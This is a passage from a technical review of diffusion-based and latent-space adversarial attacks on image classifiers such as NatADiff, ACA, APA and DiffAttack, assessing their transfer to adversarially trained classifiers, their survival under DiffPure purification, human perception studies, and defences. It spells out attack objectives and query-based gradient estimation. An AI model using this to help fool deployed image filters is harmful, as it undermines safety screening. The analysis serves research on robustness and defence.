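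$$-\frac{1}{b_t}\Big[\,n + (1-\mu)\,\omega\,(n_y - n) + \mu\,\rho\,(n_{\text{both}} - n)\Big] + s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(\tilde y \mid x_t),$$

where $b_t$ is the amount of noise at time $t$ and $\tilde y$ is the wrong label. In words, each step combines four influences: a pull toward images in general, a pull toward the true class, a pull toward images with features of both classes, and a push toward whatever the surrogate labels $\tilde y$. The numbers $\omega$, $\rho$ and $s$ set their strengths, and $\mu$ divides the pull between the true class and the mixture.

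Collins and colleagues start with $\mu = 0.2$, so the true class keeps four fifths of its usual pull. If the finished image doesn't fool the surrogate, they raise $\mu$ and $s$ and generate the image again. With $\mu = 0$ the formula reduces to plain classifier guidance, as in AdvDiff. The pull toward the mixture doesn't use the surrogate's gradient, so in principle it can add features that would mislead any classifier.

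Whether the images resemble natural errors is less clear. Collins and colleagues use the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by a network's internal features, with lower values for more similar sets. These are the distances with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Attack | Choice of wrong label | Distance from ImageNet-A | Distance from ordinary ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
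| Plain guidance | Random | 92.4 | 48.9 |
| NatADiff | Random | 77.3 | 66.5 |
| Plain guidance | Similar to the true label | 92.7 | 50.2 |
| NatADiff | Similar to the true label | 95.9 | 51.4 |

Collins and colleagues conclude that NatADiff's images are closer to natural errors than those from plain guidance. That is true for random wrong labels, but with similar labels, which gave better transfer from this surrogate, NatADiff's images are slightly further away than plain guidance's. The distance may also be a poor measure of naturalness. DiffAttack's edited photographs score 76.8, about as well as the best NatADiff images. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the source photographs, but those score worse before the attack, at 94.7.

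### A latent attack with a pixel budget

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, combine a latent search with a pixel budget. They use only Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, with no diffusion steps. The attack encodes a photograph $x$, adjusts the latent $z$ for 150 steps and decodes the result, $D(z)$. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[L\big(\theta, r(D(z)), y\big)\big] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(|D(z)_i - x_i| - \epsilon,\;0\big).$$

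The first part is the surrogate's loss, averaged over random resizing and cropping $r$ as in EOT. The second part penalizes brightness values that move more than $\epsilon = 16/255$. This penalty replaces PGD's clipping because clipping the pixels and encoding them again would disturb the latent.

The limit is therefore soft. With the attack's setting of $\lambda = 10$, moving every value 4/255 beyond the budget adds a penalty of only about 0.16. Cross-entropy can rise by several units when an attack succeeds, so exceeding the budget may improve the attack's objective overall. A result at a soft 16/255 is not strictly comparable with one from an attack that clips.

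Shaar and colleagues argue that the decoder turns small latent changes into smooth, large-scale changes in the image, which are more likely to transfer between architectures. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, their attack fooled an undefended ViT-B/16 on 71.3% of images, compared with 29.4% for DiffAttack. The decoder doesn't guarantee a natural image, because artefacts still build up in the latent during the search. To limit them, the attack blurs the latent change every ten steps.

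### Why natural attacks might get past adversarial training

The case for natural attacks against adversarially trained classifiers has four premises:

1. Adversarial training protects only the region within the training budget of real images.
2. A natural attack moves the image beyond that region.
3. The defended classifier makes mistakes there, and an attack built on a surrogate finds them.
4. People still see the true label.

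The limit on protection follows from the training objective. The claim about distance is reasonable for ACA and Natural Color Fool because both can change pixels by large amounts. A generated image has no original to measure from, so the claim must instead be that no correctly classified real image lies nearby. The last premise can only be checked with human viewers, which the next section discusses.

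The premise about shared mistakes is the hardest to defend. A classifier without a guarantee may still give the right answer, and any mistakes it makes may differ from the surrogate's. Suppose a defended classifier ignores $h$ and puts its boundary at 0.2, while the surrogate puts its own at −0.3. The surrogate's on-manifold errors are between −0.3 and 0, and the defended classifier labels all of those points correctly. On-manifold examples transfer only if both classifiers misplace the boundary in the same direction.

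If defended and undefended classifiers rely on the same shortcuts, examples that exploit those shortcuts would fool both, so there is some reason to expect NatADiff's examples to transfer. The argument is weaker for attacks that rely mainly on an undefended surrogate's gradient, because even when they search a latent space, the gradient steers them toward whatever features that surrogate uses.

### Why they might get past purification

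Natural attacks are expected to survive purification because they produce images on the manifold. A purifier moves images to the manifold and doesn't change those already on it. Jianqi Chen and colleagues add that DiffAttack's perturbation has already gone through a denoising process much like the purifier's, so it should survive another.

However, real purifiers can also change images that are already on the manifold. DiffPure's random noise can move an image along the manifold as well as back to it. In the two-number example, a random shift of 0.2 in either direction has about a half chance of moving (0.1, 0) to (0.3, 0), where the classifier is right. The same randomness can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. DiffAttack's perturbation has survived only DDIM, which adds no noise.

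The other weak premise is that the attack's images are on the manifold, because a generator only approximates it. Suppose a generator has learned the line $h = -0.1t$ instead of $h = 0$. The original classifier scores every point on the generator's line at −0.2, including (1, −0.1) at $t = 1$, so it mislabels every positive image the generator produces. The attacker would take these images for on-manifold examples, but projecting them onto the true line would correct all of those with $t$ above 0.2. A purifier that used the same flawed generator would correct none of them.

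Whether a natural example survives may therefore depend on how similar the attacker's generator is to the purifier's. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem for attackers. Encoding and decoding a photograph loses fine texture, and the decoder can produce only a small subset of possible images. That subset may contain no misclassified image close to the original.

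### How guidance can bring back small perturbations

Another weakness of classifier guidance is that it was meant for classifiers trained on noisy images, but attackers usually take their gradients from an ordinary undefended classifier. Vaeth (2024) notes in *GradCheck* that training on noisy images resembles adversarial training.

Ordinary training doesn't ensure that a classifier's gradient points toward real features of a class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) explains that the gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting the classifier's loss or accuracy. In its experiments, changing images to raise the probability of a chosen class added less adversarial noise and more features of that class when the classifier was robust than when it was ordinarily trained. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*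 (2024) proves that guidance from an off-the-shelf classifier is more sensitive to such misleading gradients.

Collins and colleagues suggest that during an attack, the diffusion model pulls the image toward the manifold while the classifier pushes it toward the nearest region that it mislabels. That region is often a pocket of ordinary adversarial examples just off the manifold, so the image ends up there. In the two-number example, the classifier's push is ten times stronger across the line than along it, so $h$ ends up slightly below zero unless the pull back to the line is very strong. The finished image looks natural because it is nearly the image the diffusion model would have drawn anyway, plus a small perturbation. A purifier should be able to remove that perturbation, as it removes those made by PGD.

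*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) describes one remedy, in which a robust classifier restricts the gradients of the ordinary one. NatADiff averages the surrogate's output over rotated, cropped and shifted copies of the image, because small perturbations rarely keep their effect under all of these changes. In Collins and colleagues' early experiments, this averaging was not enough to produce natural errors, so they added the pull toward a mixture of both classes.

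Researchers can check for the problem by generating an image twice from the same starting noise, with and without guidance. When Collins and colleagues did this with plain guidance, the two images were almost identical, differing only by an ordinary small perturbation. With NatADiff, the two images differed visibly.

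## Do natural attacks made on undefended classifiers fool defended ones?

Natural attacks fool the older adversarially trained classifiers almost as often as they fool undefended ones. There is much less evidence about modern adversarial training. The transfer experiments tested only one such classifier, which resisted the strongest attacks better but still mislabeled over 40% of the images. The published rates overstate what the attacks achieve, because classifiers get some of these images wrong without any attack, and some images no longer show the object they are supposed to show.

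### The older defended classifiers

Collins and colleagues made adversarial examples on an undefended ResNet-50 and tried them on eight other classifiers, two of them adversarially trained. They call one of these two a ResNet, but it is probably IncRes-v2ens. They cite the 2017 competition on defences as its source, and its error on clean images is 3.0%, close to the 2.6% that Jiang and colleagues measured for IncRes-v2ens.

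The table shows the share of images each target mislabelled. NCF is Natural Color Fool, and "plain guidance" is the AdvDiff method. The "no attack" row applies to the photographs that PGD, NCF, DiffAttack and ACA start from.

| Attack | Inception v3, undefended | Inception v3, adversarially trained | ResNet-152, undefended | "ResNet", adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.6% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
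| PGD | 11.8% | 8.1% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| NCF | 33.4% | 31.2% | 37.3% | 28.2% |
| DiffAttack | 47.1% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 35.3% |
| ACA | 53.3% | 53.1% | 52.7% | 49.8% |
| Plain guidance, similar wrong label | 42.5% | 41.1% | 44.3% | 38.7% |
| NatADiff, random wrong label | 60.1% | 58.9% | 56.5% | 55.3% |
| NatADiff, similar wrong label | 68.3% | 66.8% | 72.1% | 65.3% |

The two Inception columns are the better comparison because both classifiers have the same architecture. Adversarial training lowered the error by less than four points for every attack. Collins and colleagues conclude that it gave no meaningful protection against NatADiff, and that is right for these two classifiers.

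The contrast between 4.9% for PGD and 65.3% for NatADiff is weak evidence that the defence stops pixel perturbations but lets natural attacks through. Plain PGD on a ResNet-50 transfers poorly even to undefended targets, adding only about two points of error on ResNet-152 and four on Inception v3. A pixel attack designed for transfer would be a fairer comparison, but Collins and colleagues didn't include one.

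### The same attacks on fifteen targets

In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared several natural attacks on eleven undefended and four adversarially trained classifiers. They averaged each target's accuracy over many surrogates, so the result depends less on the choice of any one surrogate.

Their comparison includes APA, which Jiang and colleagues developed from ACA. APA first fine-tunes the diffusion model on the photograph, so that changes to the latent disturb the picture less. It then attacks the latent with momentum steps, as ACA does, and also uses the surrogate's gradient during individual denoising steps. APA-SG uses ACA's shortcut to compute the gradient, while APA-GC computes the gradient through the whole denoising process.

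| Attack | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, defended | Clean accuracy lost, undefended | Clean accuracy lost, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.4% | 83.2% | | |
| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 43.9% | 56% | 47% |
| ACA | 38.6% | 35.4% | 57% | 57% |
| NatADiff | 34.3% | 34.5% | no originals | no originals |
| APA-SG | 28.0% | 26.0% | 69% | 69% |
| APA-GC | 17.7% | 16.5% | 80% | 80% |

The last two columns divide the loss by the accuracy without an attack. Except for DiffAttack, the agreement is almost suspiciously good.

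However, the two groups of targets also differ in architecture. All four defended classifiers are Inception models (Inc-v3adv, Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens), while the undefended group includes transformers and other newer designs, which were mostly harder to fool. An undefended Inception v3 is a closer match for the three defended Inception v3 models. Under DiffAttack, it kept 34.5% accuracy, while those three averaged 41.5%. The corresponding figures were 32.8% and 33.7% for ACA, 30.1% and 33.8% for NatADiff, and 12.4% and 15.5% for APA-GC. So the defence helped a little, most of all against DiffAttack. This makes sense because DiffAttack keeps the result close to the original photograph and so behaves most like an attack with small perturbations.

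Yuhang Chen and colleagues also ran two stronger pixel attacks, PI-FGSM and S²I-FGSM, which are designed for transfer, on the undefended targets. They reduced accuracy to 44.3% and 41.9%. The natural attacks DiffAttack and ACA beat them by only a few points, NatADiff by 8 to 10, and APA-GC by at least 24. The comparison on defended targets omits both pixel attacks, although they would have been most useful there.

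Raw rates from different papers are hard to compare even for the same classifier. Inc-v3ens3 mislabels 20.6% of clean images in this study and 6.8% in Jiang and colleagues' study, although both used a standard set of 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. Differences in image resizing are a likely cause.

### Asking the target directly

The strongest results of Yuhang Chen and colleagues come from their own attack, which has no surrogate. It inverts a photograph through the last five of 20 denoising steps, then alternates between denoising and improving the latent with the target's help. Let $S(z)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the target gives to its most likely wrong label when it sees the decoded latent $z$. In the version that they tested on defended targets, the attacker tries $q$ random directions $u_k$ and estimates the gradient as

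$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{S(z+\eta u_k)-S(z)}{\eta}\,u_k,$$

where $\eta$ is a small step. A direction that makes the wrong label more probable gets a positive weight, and one that makes it less probable gets a negative weight. The attacker moves every latent value by a fixed amount in the direction of the estimate's sign, within a limit, and goes on to the next denoising step.

With up to 360 queries per image, the attack left the four defended classifiers with 15.5% accuracy on average. Doubling the queries reduced this to 9.6%. When the attack also used the diffusion model's representation of the runner-up class to steer the denoising, accuracy fell to 5.5%. The undefended classifiers had accuracies of 21.3%, 12.1% and 6.1% in the same three settings, so the defended ones were no harder to fool.

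These numbers do not measure transfer, because the target's own probabilities determine every change to the image, and an image tailored to one target need not fool another. The results show that misclassified images exist close to ordinary photographs in the latent space, but not that an attacker can find them with an undefended surrogate. The attack also requires a target that answers hundreds of queries with full probabilities. When Yuhang Chen and colleagues adapted an older attack that receives only the predicted label, it left an undefended ResNet-50 with between 37.9% and 45.2% accuracy, even with up to 7,200 queries. Their own attack left it with 10.3% after 720 queries. Returning only labels therefore makes this kind of attack considerably weaker, but it does not affect APA-GC, which left the defended classifiers with 16.5% accuracy without querying them.

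### A more robust target

All the defended targets so far have little robustness to begin with. Jiang and colleagues also tested ViT-B-CvSt, a vision transformer with convolutional input layers that was trained with a more modern form of adversarial training. Their surrogate was an undefended ViT-B, which should help the attacker because its design is related to the target's.

The table shows error rates. The third column gives the average for Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens. SemAdv, which Jiang and colleagues call SAE, shifts the hue and saturation of the whole image. DiffPGD-MI adds a pixel perturbation and then passes the image through a diffusion model.

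| Attack | Nine undefended targets | Three older defended targets | ViT-B-CvSt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.6% | 6.1% | 8.4% |
| SemAdv | 36.2% | 25.1% | 38.9% |
| NCF | 35.4% | 27.0% | 35.8% |
| DiffPGD-MI | 44.1% | 31.0% | 19.7% |
| ACA | 58.7% | 58.5% | 51.1% |
| APA-SG | 66.2% | 65.8% | 45.6% |
| APA-GC | 74.8% | 72.5% | 42.1% |

APA-GC drops from first to third on ViT-B-CvSt. It has the most exact gradient of the three latent attacks, which helps on undefended and weakly defended targets but seems to hurt here, plausibly because an exact gradient leads toward whatever the undefended surrogate relies on, including features that a robust classifier ignores. ACA follows the surrogate less closely and changes more of the picture. The two colour attacks do as well on ViT-B-CvSt as on undefended classifiers, and much better than on the older defended ones, probably because adversarial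 training against small perturbations doesn't make a classifier resist changes of hue.

Jiang and colleagues report averages over twelve defences of 70.2% for APA-GC and 57.5% for ACA, and describe existing defences as ineffective. The average does not show the reversal on the only modern adversarially trained target among the twelve. Still, 42% is not a success for the defence, because it is about 34 points above the error on clean images. In the large comparison by Fenaux and colleagues, pixel attacks from undefended surrogates at 4/255 raised the error of defended ImageNet classifiers by less than two points on average.

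In one other experiment, Fazlija and colleagues attacked a robust classifier from RobustBench, but with white-box access. They chose an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the most robust ResNet-50 on the list at 4/255. DiffAttack fooled it on 45.2% of photographs, ACA on 42.8% and NCF on 92.2%. On an undefended ResNet-50, Collins and colleagues measured white-box rates of 92.5%, 78.8% and 74.8%, respectively. The comparison is rough, because the images differ and Fazlija and colleagues kept only photographs that their classifier labelled correctly and confidently. Like the ViT-B-CvSt results, it suggests that adversarial training weakens the diffusion attacks but has no visible effect against recolouring. ACA examples made on an undefended surrogate also seem unlikely to fool this ResNet-50 much more often than the 42.8% that ACA achieved with full access.

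Few tests check whether natural attacks made on undefended classifiers fool defended ones. One column in one comparison covers transfer to a modern adversarially trained classifier, but it doesn't include NatADiff or DiffAttack.

### Natural examples behind a purifier

Collins and colleagues also tested two preprocessing defences. One averages a classifier's probabilities over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of the image, and the other is DiffPure. The first three columns of results are for the ResNet-50 they used to make the examples, and the last is for the adversarially trained "ResNet" with DiffPure in front.

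| Attack | ResNet-50 alone | With averaged copies | With DiffPure | Adversarially trained, with DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4% | 14.5% | 21.9% | 23.3% |
| NCF | 74.8% | 60.2% | 68.8% | 53.9% |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 73.9% | 45.9% | 37.3% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 64.2% | 60.8% | 57.3% |
| Plain guidance, random wrong label | 99.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| NatADiff, similar wrong label | 99.3% | 96.6% | 71.3% | 61.0% |

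The error rates in the DiffPure columns need correcting because this version of the purifier causes many errors itself. The adversarially trained classifier mislabelled 4.9% of the PGD images without DiffPure and 23.3% with it. PGD alone had almost no effect on that classifier, so most of the extra 18 points must come from the purifier. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure sometimes lowered accuracy, but they give no error rate for purified clean photographs.

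If roughly a fifth of purified photographs are misclassified even without an attack, then only about 25 points of DiffAttack's 45.9% success rate on ResNet-50 come from the attack, down from 87 without the purifier. This weakens the argument that DiffAttack's perturbation survives purification because it has already been through a similar denoising process, since most of its effect is lost. ACA and NatADiff survive purification better. NCF's success rate against the adversarially trained classifier even rises with purification, from 28.2% to 53.9%, which is more than DiffPure's own errors would explain. Collins and colleagues suspect that NCF's strange colours put the image in a region where the diffusion model can no longer recover the original.

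Jiang and colleagues combined the two kinds of defence by running DiffPure on images before passing them to Inc-v3ens3. Adding DiffPure raised the error on clean images from 6.8% to 15.4% and gave very little protection against the attacks. APA-GC's success rate fell from 72.5% to 71.2%, while ACA's rose from 59.8% to 63.7% and NCF's rose from 27.4% to 39.6%. The largest drop was for DiffPGD-MI, which starts from a pixel perturbation, and it was less than five percentage points.

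### How many of these images would fail with no attack?

For attacks that edit a photograph, the clean photograph is an incomplete baseline, because passing a picture through a diffusion model may confuse a classifier even without an attack. Jiang and colleagues checked this by reconstructing the photographs with their fine-tuned model and no attack. Undefended classifiers mislabelled 7.6% of the reconstructions and 6.8% of the originals, so the diffusion model alone explains almost none of APA's success. A stricter control would shift the latent at random by as much as the attack does and count the errors again. Jiang and colleagues show pictures of such random shifts, which can also spoil the image, but their error comparison does not include randomly shifted images.

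NatADiff generates its images from scratch, and Collins and colleagues do not report how often classifiers mislabel Stable Diffusion's images when there is no attack. The rate could be substantial. The prompt is the name of a class, and ImageNet uses "crane" for both a bird and a machine, so a prompt for one can produce the other. When the class is a dog breed, the generator may also draw a dog of no particular breed. The classifier's answer counts as an error if it differs from the prompt, even if it fits the picture.

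Plain guidance gives a rough estimate of this missing baseline. Its images differ from unguided ones only by an ordinary small perturbation, and PGD's small perturbations hardly transferred in these experiments. Yet with random wrong labels, the adversarially trained "ResNet" mislabelled 31.4% of the plain-guidance images made on ResNet-50, 35.6% of those made on Inception v3 and 34.4% of those made on ViT-H, a very large vision transformer. These rates varied little with the surrogate, which would be odd if the perturbation were causing the errors. On ResNet-50 itself, averaging over altered copies cut plain guidance's success rate from 99.6% to 35.2%, which suggests that the defence removed the attack's effect and that about a third of the images would have been mislabelled anyway.

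NatADiff with its guidance turned down suggests a similar error rate. At the weakest setting, the same adversarially trained classifier mislabelled between 30% and 38% of the images, depending on the surrogate. This is weak evidence, because each run had only 50 images and the prompt still mixed in some of the wrong class.

If a third of NatADiff's images would be misclassified even without the attack, its 65.3% success rate means that the attack caused errors on about 48% of the images that would otherwise have been classified correctly. The same calculation gives 48% for ACA, whose photographs start with an error rate of 3.0%. NatADiff's clear lead over ACA on this classifier could therefore be an effect of the missing baseline. The estimate is crude because NatADiff samples its images differently from plain guidance and may have a different error rate without the attack. Collins and colleagues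 could settle the matter by generating the same 2,000 images with the attack switched off.

The paper's variations on NatADiff also cast some doubt on the idea that features of the wrong class explain the attack's success. When the researchers removed only the pull toward a mixture of both classes, the random-label version still fooled the adversarially trained ResNet on 48.7% of images, down from 55.3% at the usual setting. Shortcuts shared by the two classes therefore account for about seven percentage points of the success rate, at least at the usual strength of that pull.

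### How much the pictures change

PGD at 4/255 leaves a photograph looking untouched, but natural attacks usually change it visibly. Jiang and colleagues measured the change with SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. Reconstruction without an attack scored 0.85, APA-GC 0.69 and ACA 0.61. Yuhang Chen and colleagues noticed an extra aircraft in one of ACA's pictures, and a distorted brick wall and scribble-like patterns in APA's.

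So a natural attack that beats PGD has usually also changed the image much more, and none of these studies compares the two at an equal amount of visible change. Some evidence suggests that a large change isn't essential. A version of APA that adjusts the text prompt's representation instead of the latent scored 0.82 on SSIM, barely below plain reconstruction, and still fooled undefended targets on 62.1% of images with a ResNet-50 surrogate. This version would be the most interesting one to test on a robust classifier, but the defence comparison leaves it out.

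### Do people notice?

Fazlija and colleagues ran the most careful human study of these attacks, with 346 participants recruited online. Participants first had to pass a colour blindness test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from one attack, in random order, plus six attention checks. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

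All the attacked images had fooled the robust ResNet-50. The cAdv attack uses a colourisation network to recolour regions of the image. AdvPP, another attack, uses a generative model to preserve the original image's meaning.

| Attack | Success on the robust ResNet-50 | Rating of attacked images | Rating of real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
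| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Fazlija and colleagues counted an attack as imperceptible only if the gap in ratings was no more than 0.2. They used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the ratings are that close, so an inconclusive difference wasn't enough to pass. All six attacks failed, with gaps between five and fourteen times the limit. AdvPP, the most convincing attack, fooled the classifier least often, and NCF, which fooled it most often, looked the most modified.

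The study also undermines the usual evidence for naturalness, the Fréchet inception distance, which Collins and colleagues and Yuhang Chen and colleagues both rely on. When Fazlija and colleagues computed a similar metric with a newer network, NCF scored as the most realistic attack and AdvPP as the least, the reverse of how people judged them.

Two things limit what the ratings show. Participants knew that some images were edited and looked for signs of it, which a person scrolling through pictures would not do. Also, Fazlija and colleagues suggest that an attacker with full access to a robust classifier may need cruder changes to fool it than to fool an undefended surrogate. Transferred examples may therefore look better than the ones participants rated.

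### Do people still see the right object?

The ratings measure whether an image looks edited. A garishly red lizard is still a lizard, and a classifier that calls it something else is wrong. A more serious objection is that some images no longer match their original labels, in which case the classifier may be right. Fazlija and colleagues didn't ask participants to name the object, but they describe ACA's outputs as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn abstractly.

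Collins and colleagues did check labels, by showing 60 NatADiff images to each of 22 people and asking whether each image contained the true class, the wrong class or neither. People chose the true class 91% of the time, the wrong class 7% and neither 2%. Even if every image in the last two groups had counted as a success, excluding those successes would lower the attack's success rate against the adversarially trained "ResNet" only from 65.3% to about 56%.

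The test was easy to pass, however. Collins and colleagues took the images from 148 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which they picked because untrained people can recognise them. An image with both objects could count as showing the true class, and participants chose from a short list instead of naming what they saw. The similar-label attack works on classes that are close in meaning, and Collins and colleagues concede that many of its errors are subtle, such as one dog breed for another. An ordinary viewer can't tell whether such an image shows the right breed, so nobody knows how often those images still showed the true class.

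They concede two further problems. With a stronger pull toward the mixed class, some images contained both objects, and in others the wrong object completely replaced the right one. Success against the adversarially trained "ResNet" kept rising as the pull grew stronger, to 68.0%, so the success rate counts these failures as successes. Random-label attacks on ViT-H also produced such poor images that they say the artefacts "artificially inflate the attack success rate". Those images fooled the adversarially trained "ResNet" 71.3% of the time, the highest figure for any attack they tried on it in the main comparison.

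### What the attackers reply

Collins and colleagues answer the concern about artefacts well, at least for their main result. They saw the collapse in quality only for random labels on ViT-H, and the similar-label version succeeded against the adversarially trained "ResNet" 65% to 70% of the time with all three surrogates. They also chose a weak pull toward the mixed class after inspecting images by hand, giving up some success to keep the labels intact. They remark that a label loss of 9% is comparable to the 10% that Dai and colleagues reported for handwritten digits, but this is less persuasive because it only shows that another attack has the same flaw.

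Their most practical reply is that an attacker can look at the images before using them and throw away the bad ones. For security this is close to decisive, because someone who wants to get one picture past a filter needs only one that works and can discard one in ten. But it does not justify the published success rates, which still include the bad images.

The size of the change is also a fairly weak objection, because natural attacks drop the limit on pixel changes on purpose, and an attacker trying to get past a filter may not mind if the picture looks edited. The attacker does need people to recognise the object, and these studies have checked that least.

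Visible damage doesn't seem to explain transfer by itself, either. In a follow-up, Fazlija and colleagues tested the images they had crafted on the robust ResNet-50 against four undefended architectures. How real an image looked to people had almost no correlation with how many of the four it fooled. If classifiers failed only because the pictures were ruined, the worst-looking images should have transferred best. But this test ran from a defended surrogate to undefended targets. The same check in the other direction, on images that had fooled a defended classifier like ViT-B-CvSt, would better show whether natural attacks beat modern adversarial training or just spoil the picture.

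## Can classifiers be defended against natural attacks?

Defences fail against natural attacks partly because they were designed only for small pixel changes. Training a classifier on changes of colour, shape or latent code makes it much more resistant to those changes, and sometimes to related ones. But it still makes many mistakes under attack and often loses accuracy on clean images. The newest defences have also not yet been tested against a convincing adaptive attack.

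Some failures would remain under any defence, because on-manifold examples are inputs the classifier could misclassify in ordinary use, and even a perfect purifier leaves them unchanged. A defence can still make these errors rarer and harder to find.

### Real photographs that classifiers get wrong

ImageNet-A tests a defence against natural errors without any attack. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), ImageNet-A's creators chose its 7,500 photographs by running an undefended ResNet-50 on images that users had uploaded and tagged. They deleted every image that the network labelled correctly or got wrong with low confidence, then removed by hand those that showed several objects.

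The photographs therefore resemble transferred examples, except that an undefended surrogate is used to select images instead of perturbing them. According to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), they also fool networks that weren't used to select them. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on such photographs, while some other ways of varying the training data raised it by a few per cent.

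Choosing images that ResNet-50 misclassifies ought to favour classifiers that make different mistakes. Adversarial training changes which features a classifier relies on, so it might be expected to help. Accuracy dropped instead, which suggests that defended and undefended classifiers share many natural errors. But part of the drop may be the usual loss of accuracy on clean images, and adversarial training has improved since 2019.

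### Training in a generator's latent space

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, adapted adversarial training so that the attacker changes an image's latent code instead of its pixels:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{n} \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(\theta, D(z_n+\zeta), y_n\big)$$

Here $z_n$ is the latent code of training image $n$, $D$ is the decoder that turns a code into an image, and $\eta$ limits how far each entry of the code can move. Every training example is therefore an image the decoder can produce.

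They wanted better accuracy on new images and achieved it on synthetic letters, whose manifold they knew exactly, especially when training images were scarce. The gain was smaller on handwritten characters and smaller still on pictures of clothing, where their generator approximated the manifold less well. Training on adversarially chosen shifts, shears, rotations and changes of size, which needs no generator, restored the gain.

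Nobody knows the exact manifold of real photographs, so Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, changed the data to fit a generator. They trained StyleGAN, a GAN that draws realistic images, on photographs from ten broad ImageNet classes. They then replaced each of about 77,000 photographs with the closest image that StyleGAN could produce. On these images they trained ResNet-50 classifiers against pixel attacks, against latent attacks, and against both at once. The combined objective, dual manifold adversarial training, adds the two worst-case losses:

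$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(\theta, D(z_n)+\delta, y_n\big) + \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(\theta, D(z_n+\zeta), y_n\big)\Big]$$

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD at 4/255 | Under latent PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Against pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| Against latent attacks | 78.1% | 0.3% | 27.5% |
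| Against both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

In the two-number example, latent training alone corrects the boundary along the manifold but leaves the classifier sensitive to changes off it. Pixel training alone does roughly the reverse.

The combination also helped against attacks not used in training. Compared with pixel training alone, it raised accuracy from 19.8% to 31.8% under adversarial fog, from 46.4% to 51.2% under adversarial snow, and from 42.0% to 51.4% under an ℓ2 attack. Pixel training alone had already helped a good deal against fog and snow, which reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy to below 0.1%. Pixel training therefore gives some protection against unfamiliar attacks, as long as the changes are moderate.

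The apparent gain in clean accuracy may be misleading. When Lin and colleagues tested the same classifiers on the original photographs, the ordinary one scored 67.2%, the pixel-trained one 71.1% and the dual one 74.7%. But all three had trained on StyleGAN's versions of the photographs. An ordinary classifier trained on the photographs themselves would probably have scored higher than 67.2%, so we don't know how much accuracy the defenses lose on real photographs.

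The attacks used each defended classifier's own gradients, which is a stricter test than transfer from an undefended surrogate. However, the latent attack searched StyleGAN, the same generator the defence had trained on, so it could only produce images that StyleGAN can generate. Attacks such as ACA and NatADiff use diffusion models, which can change images in other ways. Even with the attack limited to StyleGAN, the dual classifier classified only a fifth of the attacked images correctly.

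### Training against a perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, kept the pixels but replaced the pixel budget with a measure of how different two images look. The measure, called LPIPS, runs both images through a neural network and compares its internal activations. If $\phi(x)$ lists the activations from all layers, after scaling to make the layers comparable, the distance is

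$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2,$$

and the training objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x',x) \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

To check the measure, they showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the share of people who noticed a difference correlated at 0.94 with the perceptual distance computed with AlexNet, an early image network. A slight recolouring and a slight warping can have very different pixel distances but similar perceptual distances, so a single limit on perceptual distance can cover both.

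The table shows accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. StAdv warps the image, and ReColorAdv shifts its colours. "All five" is the share of images a classifier gets right under every one of five attacks, which also include ℓ2 and JPEG-based perturbations. The LPA attack searches within a perceptual budget.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
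| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ budget | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 budget | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual budget | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

The perceptual classifier had trained on none of the five attacks, so its 32.5% score is a real improvement. But the defense lowered its accuracy on clean images by 16.5 points. On CIFAR-10, the version with the best combined score (27.8%, against four attacks) was 23 points less accurate on clean images than an undefended classifier.

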